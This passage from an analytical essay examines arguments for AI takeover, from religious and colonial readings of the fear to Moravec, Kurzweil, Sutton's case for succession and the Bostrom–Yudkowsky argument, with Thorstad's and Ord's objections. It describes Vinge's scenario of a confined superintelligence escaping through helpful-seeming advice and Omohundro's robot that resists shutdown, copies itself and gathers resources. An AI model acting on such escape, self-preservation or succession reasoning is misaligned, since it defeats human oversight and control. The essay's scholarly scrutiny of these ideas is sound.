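Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, looks for the origin of these expectations in Judaism and Christianity. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) he compared popular books on robotics with ancient writings about the end of the world, and in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he examined the same ideas in magazines, films and government reports. His main examples are the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expect machines to surpass humanity.

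Ancient apocalyptic writers saw a world divided between good and evil, in which good people suffered because evil was winning. Geraci finds a similar division between mind and body in the futurists' books. In the futurists' view, the mind is what matters, and the body holds it back by learning slowly, forgetting quickly and dying. The ancient writers expected God to put things right soon, according to a fixed plan. The futurists expect evolution and technical progress to do so, and they also consider this process unstoppable and close to its goal.

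The ancient believers expected a perfect new kingdom to follow, in which they would live forever in glorified bodies. Similarly, the futurists expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual world, and some hope to recreate the dead as detailed simulations. Geraci went a little too far when he told AI and Faith that the match with Protestant ideas of history and salvation was perfect. His own article mentions exceptions such as Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Futurists sometimes use religious language themselves, as when Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest".

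Geraci's parallel fits people who welcome the machines much better than people who fear them. In his account superior machines bring salvation, while in the usual takeover scenario they bring nothing good. A frightening counterpart to the salvation story appeared in 2010, when a member of LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic and wrote that the post had done some readers psychological damage. Other members recognised in it the hell they had heard about in Sunday school. The episode is a poor guide to the belief in general, because the standard argument that machines will take over involves no judgement of individual sinners.

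Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, and the psychologist Fraser Watts observe in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AGI always seems to lie in the future, so AI resembles a millenarian project, one that looks forward to a coming transformation of the world. The Wire's *Thinking intelligently about machine intelligence* more harshly likens the forecasters to doomsday cults, which find a new date whenever the old one passes. This pattern of postponement does not fit Huang and Andreessen, who now claim that AGI has already arrived, although their definitions are easy to dispute.

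A more basic reply is that a claim can resemble prophecy and still be true. Geraci accepts this and treats the accuracy of the forecasts separately from their religious form. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the warnings of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and suggests that implicit religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overstate the danger of AI relative to that of climate change. Yet climate scientists also warn of a coming catastrophe and call on people to change their ways. Anyone who wants to know whether they are right has to look at temperature records and physics, just as anyone judging the warnings about AI has to look at the evidence for them.

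The resemblance still affects how much weight the number of believers deserves. If people raised on stories of judgement and salvation would find a machine apocalypse convincing with or without good evidence, then its popularity among them is little reason to believe it. This does not weaken the arguments for takeover themselves.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

Čapek's robots justify killing humanity partly by claiming to be more intelligent. Europeans had long used similar reasoning about other people. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people are fit to plan and others only to carry out plans, and colonial rulers later claimed to govern less rational peoples for their own good. According to the colonial reading of takeover stories, this assumption survives in them because people whose countries ruled others in the name of superior intelligence find it natural that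 a superior intelligence would one day rule them. H. G. Wells drew the comparison openly in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), whose narrator asks readers to remember how European settlers destroyed the Tasmanians before they judge the Martian invaders.

Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents a paper by Syed Mustafa Ali whose title links "existential risk" to what he calls "White Crisis". Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that most dystopian stories about AI are by and for young white men. If she is right, many people who imagine machine rule belong to a group with an unusually high position to lose. Geraci acknowledges in *Religion among Robots* that his own discipline, the study of religion, arose as a tool of empire.

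Most of this need not undermine the argument for AI takeover, which is a prediction about what a capable machine would do. A machine could seize power without having any right to rule. The colonial comparison is a stronger objection to the assumption that the cleverer side wins. European empires had guns, ships, local allies and the diseases they carried, and the people they conquered were no less intelligent. Colonial history therefore gives little support to the idea that intelligence by itself brings power, though it shows how badly people can fare against a much better equipped opponent.

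### Japan's friendlier robots

If religion shapes what people expect from machines, a country with a different religious history should have different expectations. Geraci gives Japan as an example. In Shinto, the native tradition, spiritual power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as in people and gods, so a robot with a spirit is not unnatural. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928, some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the accession of Emperor Hirohito.

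Japanese Buddhism offers another way to include machines. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci warns against making too much of this, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori said no one could be sure a robot would ever become conscious.

These examples show that Japan has friendly stories about robots, but a few ceremonies and engineers' remarks are not enough to establish what most Japanese people believe. Survey evidence supports part of the contrast. Cave and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about having AI as a friend. Shinto is unlikely to explain this, because it is not native to South Korea, where Christianity has a large following. People who welcome a robot companion may also still fear a takeover.

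Religion also does not easily explain why attitudes differ among countries with a Christian past. Germans, for instance, appear to be more hopeful about AI than Americans. Wages, job security and trust in technology companies could all matter more than religion.

### Whether the stories cause the belief

The fear is older than any machine that could justify it, which is the best reason to think that stories contribute to it. An essay for Oxford University Press (2018) collects British press reports from the years after the Second World War, when computers could do little more than arithmetic. Newspapers predicted that humans might become "degenerate serfs" or die out as victims of their own inventions. When the public first saw a pilot model of a computer designed by Alan Turing, the press called it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. In 2016, years before ChatGPT, a British Science Association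 survey found that 36% of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, as reported in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*.

They may not have been reacting to films either. A journalist in 1950 had just lived through a war that ended with the atomic bomb, and could have distrusted the next invention without having heard of Čapek. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey repeated over several years, found that the British grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as they came to use and understand it more. If fiction were the main source of fear, familiarity with real AI should have reduced it.

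In *Scary Robots*, the four scenarios that most people had heard of are also the four that most people thought likely. This is consistent with a link between stories and belief, but the figures are totals for the whole sample and do not show whether the individuals who had heard a story were the ones who believed it. The influence could also run the other way, since people talk more about things that seem plausible. 42% thought AI likely to strengthen the military, although only 30% had heard the idea before, so some people must have found it plausible when they first read it.

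Another result is hard to reconcile with a simple media effect. Respondents with less education and income were less likely to have heard the uprising story (39%) than better-off respondents (47%). This surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator.

People seldom mention fiction when they explain AI in their own words. Of the 622 people who described it for *Scary Robots*, 14 mentioned fiction, most often the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, and only two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider the number too small for conclusions. Fiction may still have influenced the others, because people can forget where they picked up an idea. It clearly supplies a vocabulary. When Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot leaping over obstacles in 2018, people on Twitter responded with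 jokes and warnings about Skynet. Some of them were probably frightened, and others were only joking.

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but the available ones test narrower questions. In one, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, priming people's beliefs about an AI system could make them find it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. It measured their judgement of a particular system soon after the priming, not their opinion about the fate of humanity. Kestin and Soares measured such an opinion at Harvard, but they tested an argument instead of a film and had no comparison group. General attitudes to AI moved little after the developers' warnings of September 2026, which suggests that news coverage may have less effect than one might expect.

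Fiction may matter more for its influence on the people who build and govern AI than for its influence on the public. Singler believes that dystopian stories directly influence AI researchers and their work. Dihal points out that a 100-page report by the US Navy referred to the Laws of Robotics, the rules that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented to keep his fictional robots from harming people. She calls them a storytelling device. The reference shows that the report's writers knew the stories, but not whether the stories changed any of their decisions.

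A better study would follow the same people for years, recording what they watch and read and what they believe about AI. People who already worry about machines may choose different films from people who do not, so the researchers would have to measure belief before exposure. That is probably no longer possible with adults, because anyone who grew up in Britain or America has come across stories about rebellious machines many times since childhood. An experiment that shows *The Terminator* to half of a sample can measure only the effect of one more such story.

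## Futurists who expect machines to succeed humanity

Some scientists and writers regard machines as the next stage of evolution and expect humans to give way to them, much as earlier human species gave way to ours. They think ordinary invention and competition will bring this about, without any malicious machine or careless engineer, and several of them look forward to it.

### Evolution by other means

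In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published, Samuel Butler argued that humans would, in the course of ages, find themselves the inferior race to machines. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, signed "Cellarius". Butler observed that machines had developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals or plants change. In his view, machines developed according to their usefulness to people, as animals do through natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would serve machines as intellect had served humans.

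Butler imagined control passing to machines through dependence rather than revolt, as more and more people spent their lives tending them. Machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Some of this is a joke (he considers a fertile union between two steam engines), but in his point about dependence he anticipated the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

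Butler reused the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machines out of the same fear. Alan Turing cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and having a schoolmaster educate it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would look up similar situations in its memory and repeat the choices that had turned out well. Turing thought such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing explained how a machine might become intelligent, which Butler could not, but he gave almost no reason why an intelligent machine would take control.

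In 1964 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told viewers of the BBC's *Horizon* that biological evolution was nearly over and that a much faster mechanical evolution was beginning. He thought people should consider it a privilege to be stepping stones to something higher. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Humans inherit a great deal through libraries and computers as well as through their genes. Moravec argues that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture will be able to continue without human bodies, which he calls a "genetic takeover".

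All these writers assume that the more capable replace the less capable, which is only partly true in biology. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants in a given environment, and bacteria have flourished alongside more intelligent organisms for as long as those have existed. Selection by people can even work against independence. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years without bringing them any closer to independence from people. If customers keep choosing obedient machines, machines could become far more useful without becoming rivals. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on humans ceasing to do the selecting, which Moravec argues would happen through machines that reproduce themselves.

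### From computing power to intelligence

Butler gave no date beyond "in the course of ages", but Moravec tried to calculate one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimates that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

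Moravec estimated that a single AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS of computing power available to it. The target was 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings away. Computer performance was then doubling every year, though earlier doublings had taken 18 months or two years. From 1998, computers would reach the target in about 2016 if performance doubled every year, about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and about 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

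Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move this date by only years, not decades. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling up by neurons instead of by size would lower the target a hundredfold. That is fewer than seven doublings, or between seven and thirteen years. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at a similar date from a much higher estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result, 20 million billion calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure if one calculation counts as one instruction. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023.

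Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain could still be wrong by far more than a factor of a hundred. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority thought that a single neuron might compute so much that existing machines were ten billion times too weak. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, the singularity might never come.

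Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, roughly a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

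Kurzweil offered a theory of why the trend Moravec extended should continue. He argued that progress accelerates because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He put this into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Let W stand for knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing power that a given sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = bV). Together these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then multiplies the rate by spending on computers, which also rises exponentially, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between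 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

The equations fit that history, but they assume that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of useful new knowledge. If good ideas become harder to find, growth could slow no matter how much computing is available. Kurzweil does accept that any single technology reaches a limit. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to replace them, as they had replaced vacuum tubes.

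Kurzweil's singularity is a period of extremely fast but finite change. He considered equations that lead to infinity, but rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

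The date depends most on the step from computing power to intelligence. Kurzweil calls hardware as powerful as a brain necessary but not sufficient, and he acknowledges in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software is the more controversial part. His main solution is to copy the brain's design, which he expected tiny robots to map by travelling through its blood vessels. Moravec hoped to have robots repeat the evolution of animal minds. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, starting with the brainpower of a reptile and reaching human reasoning in the 2030s.

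Moravec's best evidence for this step is his explanation of why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, who had little money, went on using machines of about 1 MIPS, which he rates as barely the power of an insect. When they obtained faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. This suggests that a lack of computing power had been holding the field back. It does not show that more power would be enough for every other ability, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later attacked Kurzweil's forecast on this point.

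### From intelligence to rule

Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from the statistician I. J. Good, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A machine that thinks better than people would not necessarily govern them, but Vinge tried to show why humans could not keep it under control.

Vinge expected bans to fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids one lets another country get it first. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Over several years of thinking, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would also set him free. Vinge thought built-in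 rules would fail as well, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted competitors, and people would prefer the competitors.

The prisoner in this example wants to get out, which is natural for a human but may not be for a machine. Vinge's argument about competition does not depend on what the machine wants. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998, similarly argued that an army that waits for a human to approve each shot will lose to one that leaves the decision to faster machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose in much the same way. Each transfer of control makes sense to the people who order it. Warwick also warns that people who refuse to add computers to their brains will become a kind of subspecies.

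Moravec gave the most detailed account of how machines built to serve could end up in charge. In his 1994 talk, robots take over the work, and taxes on their companies pay everyone a pension that eventually begins at birth. Humans keep the vote and write their laws into the companies' software. To escape taxes and safety rules, the companies move their research into space. Some then go out of business, leaving research divisions with no owner or human customers. These divisions redesign themselves, compete with each other and develop much faster than anything on Earth. In *Superhumanism* (1995), a *Wired* profile by Charles Platt, Moravec says they would eventually want the planet as well. He told Platt that humanity would not last long, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless".

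People could decide differently at every stage of this story. A law could, for instance, make a company shut down its machines in space before it went bankrupt. Moravec told Platt that the arrangement was unstable and that everything would depend on how people set it up. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same conversation that people like him are "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He could reply that the laws would have to work in every country for as long as such machines existed, whereas one group of machines that escaped and multiplied might be enough to end human control. That makes a takeover over centuries more plausible, but not inevitable.

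### One forecast, opposite reactions

People who welcome this future often agree with those who dread it about what will happen. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. These technologies worried him more than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and a small group could use them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Event organisers often paired Joy as the pessimist with Kurzweil as the optimist. Kurzweil writes that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines were a century away, though he disagreed with Joy about giving up the research.

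Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects people to merge with their machines, which he argues will keep civilisation human even after most of its intelligence is no longer biological. But he also expects non-biological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century, which would make a living brain's contribution negligible. The merger may therefore be a slower form of replacement. Kurzweil predicts that the superior minds will willingly serve people who stay unenhanced, using only a trivial part of their power to look after them, but he gives little reason why they would continue to do so.

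Vinge shared the forecast but was less cheerful about it. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought there might be worse ones, since superior machines might treat humans as humans have treated animals. He wrote that, despite his optimism about technology, he would sometimes feel more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away rather than twenty.

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, expected people to go to war over whether to build godlike machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would divide into "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk extinction. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful to stop, and a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions. De Garis said he felt drawn to both sides, though he leaned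 towards building the machines. His forecast assumes that almost everyone would come to see the question as a matter of survival, but the dispute has so far been mostly peaceful.

### Sutton's case for succession, and the question of consent

Richard Sutton is now the most prominent scientist to welcome succession. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from reward. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his lectures, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks superintelligent agents will take several decades to arrive and will be an "unalloyed good".

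Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, whether the successors are machines or enhanced humans. He said that no government or organisation can decide on behalf of all humanity how the world should be run. He also said that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

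The last claim is the most doubtful, since presidents and generals are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. Sutton could answer that humans differ far less in intelligence from one another than from chimpanzees, which survive today largely where humans let them. But chimpanzees did not create humans or have any say in what humans would want.

Sutton also has a moral argument. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and thinks humans should not resist their rise. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that at a conference in Edmonton he rejected fear-based central control of AI and recommended "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together to their mutual benefit.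 Owning machines may well be wrong if they come to have interests of their own, but that would not by itself give them a right to inherit the world, and people could also avoid the problem by not building such machines. Moravec saw no wrong in keeping even very superior machines in service, because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

Critics object that humans have not consented to being succeeded by machines. When Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who do not welcome such progress, Moravec replied, "They'll get used to it!" He added that the market would leave everyone free to choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, later a robot that learns, and later still one that seems conscious and devoted to its owner. But someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to let later machines rule their grandchildren, and neither has a neighbour who buys nothing. Most people would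 probably refuse if asked, given how widely Americans support keeping AI under human control.

Defenders of succession can reply that no generation has ever had a vote on what replaces it. Moravec compares robots to children, who do not make their parents extinct by outliving them. But children replace parents who would have died anyway, and they continue the human line, which Moravec's machines would end. He does not count this as a loss because he values the knowledge and intelligence that the machines would carry on. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific".

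Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable cannot settle this disagreement, because people have no duty to hasten something just because they cannot prevent it. Someone who accepted his forecast could still work to delay succession by a century so that billions of people could live out their lives first.

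## The argument that a superintelligent machine would take control

Most of the philosophers and computer scientists who now warn of a takeover make no appeal to evolution. They ask what a very capable machine with a goal would have reason to do, and conclude that it would take control from humans unless its makers found a way to prevent this. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, traces the best-known version of the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. In outline, it has five premises:

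1. People can build a superintelligence, and sooner or later they will.
2. It could arrive quickly, once AI systems do the work of improving AI.
3. Its goals need not match human goals.
4. Almost any goal would give it reason to gain power and to stop people from interfering.
5. It could overcome human resistance.

Anyone who accepts all five has reason to expect humans to lose control by default, meaning unless somebody takes effective action to prevent it.

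### Machines that design machines

The usual case for the first premise starts from the human brain, a physical object that produces intelligence. Bostrom considers a computer simulation of one person's brain in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its makers could simplify it so that it ran faster, or simulate other people's brains. A simulated engineer who thought a hundred times faster than the original would do a century's work in a year. Human intelligence is probably not the highest possible, since a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a computer does not. Some philosophers doubt that computers can be intelligent in this general sense, but Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that they may approach the human level.

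The second premise goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wanted this to happen, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

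Suppose a machine needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor designs the next machine in six months, and that machine designs its own successor in three. If the speed keeps doubling, the total design time never passes two years, however many generations follow.

Bostrom expressed the idea as a formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. In his example, human designers alone would double a machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine has just begun to contribute as much as they do. He also assumes that improvement becomes easier in proportion to the machine's intelligence. If I is intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, this amounts to dI/dt = cI(1 + I), where c is the growth rate with human designers alone, the 1 in brackets is the human effort and the I beside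 it is the machine's. Intelligence then doubles in seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before the eighteenth month, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but if the assumptions are correct, the example shows how an ordinary rate of progress could turn into an explosion within a year and a half.

### Goals and the reasons to seek power

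Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and that skill can serve any end. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the decimals of pi. People often expect a wiser being to be kinder, and Bostrom argues that they do so because they know only human minds, which are all very much alike.

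A moral philosopher might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and act accordingly. Bostrom answers that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack that understanding. Human behaviour also suggests that intelligence does not guarantee morality, since a clever poisoner usually knows that murder is wrong. But the thesis only concerns what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goal easy to build, and the thesis does not estimate how likely a real machine would be to have bad goals.

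The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine could be dangerous even if its only goal seemed harmless, such as playing chess. His paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) lists tendencies that he expects in almost any advanced system, including protecting itself, protecting its goals and acquiring resources. Without special precautions, he writes, even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. It would not need to fear death to resist being turned off, because staying on would let it play more chess, a point he also makes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A post on the same website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that the robot would resist a programmer who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play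 less chess.

Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence. He dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. The premise therefore does not require machines to have a wish to dominate, which LeCun denies they would have.

Giving a machine a modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. This example assumes that the machine always acts to increase its certainty and that its goal gives it no reason to stop checking. An engineer could try to build a machine that stops when it is 99% sure.

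Bostrom recognises other exceptions. An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may gain nothing by trying to expand. His argument for self-preservation also assumes that the agent's goal extends into the future. A program that answers a question and then stops has little reason to preserve itself, but an AI agent managing a company's finances for ten years has considerably more.

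### Goals that nobody chose

Even if a machine's goals need not match ours, its makers might still give it good ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot do this, because they grow modern AI systems by training instead of designing them.

A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure measures how far the network's output is from a target and nudges each number in the direction that would have brought the output closer. It repeats this on enormous amounts of data. The developer understands the procedure but cannot read a goal from the resulting numbers, let alone write one into them. Training also selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

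Yudkowsky and Soares compare training a machine with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate food rich in energy. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy itself, and now that they have the technology, they make sweeteners with almost no calories. Similarly, a machine trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that only accompanied helpfulness during training, and once it had new options, it might pursue that instead of what its makers intended.

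This makes the third premise much stronger, but it does not establish the certainty in the book's title. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system and retrain it many times with a purpose in mind. They also train LLMs on human writing, so the systems learn a great deal about what people value. In 2012 Bostrom thought a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but that is no longer obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a machine may learn to describe human values without adopting them, and that a mismatch too small to notice in a chatbot could be fatal in a superintelligence. They also stress that developers would get only one try, because nobody can retrain a machine that has already taken over.

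Yudkowsky once wanted to hasten the singularity. Thorstad recalls that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring it about, and in 2001 he called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads.

### Whether the machine would win

A beginner playing chess against the world champion can predict that she will lose, even though she cannot predict the champion's moves. Bostrom argues similarly that people can expect a superintelligence to find effective plans without being able to foresee what those plans are. In his 2014 book, he expects that the first project to reach superintelligence will get so far ahead of the others that it could dominate the world.

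But chess players begin with equal forces. A champion who starts without a queen or rooks may well lose to a good amateur, and a new AI system would start without its own army, power station or chip factory. It would have to acquire them from people through persuasion, theft or trade, and those people might notice what it was doing.

A machine's advantage could come from numbers as much as from intelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. A workforce of that size that cooperated against its owners would be formidable even if no member were cleverer than a good human scientist.

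The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith likewise bases his version of the argument on fairly ordinary abilities such as hacking, earning money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that these abilities could cause great damage without destroying humanity or permanently curtailing its potential. He notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt casual claims about extinction, but taking control may require less power than killing everyone. Dictators have controlled entire countries without being able to kill everyone in them, though none has kept control permanently.

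### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Thorstad concentrates on the second premise, because he thinks the others depend on it more than people realise. If machines improve slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and governments have time to react. He calls sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and gives an example of a similar forecast that failed. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

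Research usually becomes harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they won approval for fewer than one. The research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The chip figure counts directly against Bostrom's worked example, in which roughly constant effort produces the steady improvement of computers.

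Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. Some obstacles involve hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

His last objection is that machines' performance improves much more slowly than their computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

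The best reply to the point about harder ideas is that a growing workforce can outpace them. A commenter makes it in the discussion below an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. A standard model of innovation gives

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

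where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher when good ideas run out faster. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so L = CA. Progress then depends on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates, even though each new idea is harder to find than the last.

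Whether λ is larger than β is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Bengio, Pachocki and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, cite estimates of a closely related number, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up after full automation if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If such values persisted and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half. The group warns that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

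Thorstad's point about bottlenecks has held up better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments need ever more computing power as AI systems grow, and that nobody yet knows whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does the same research tasks more efficiently from AI that can do more of the tasks. With efficiency gains alone, progress eventually stalls because the tasks that still need humans delay the rest.

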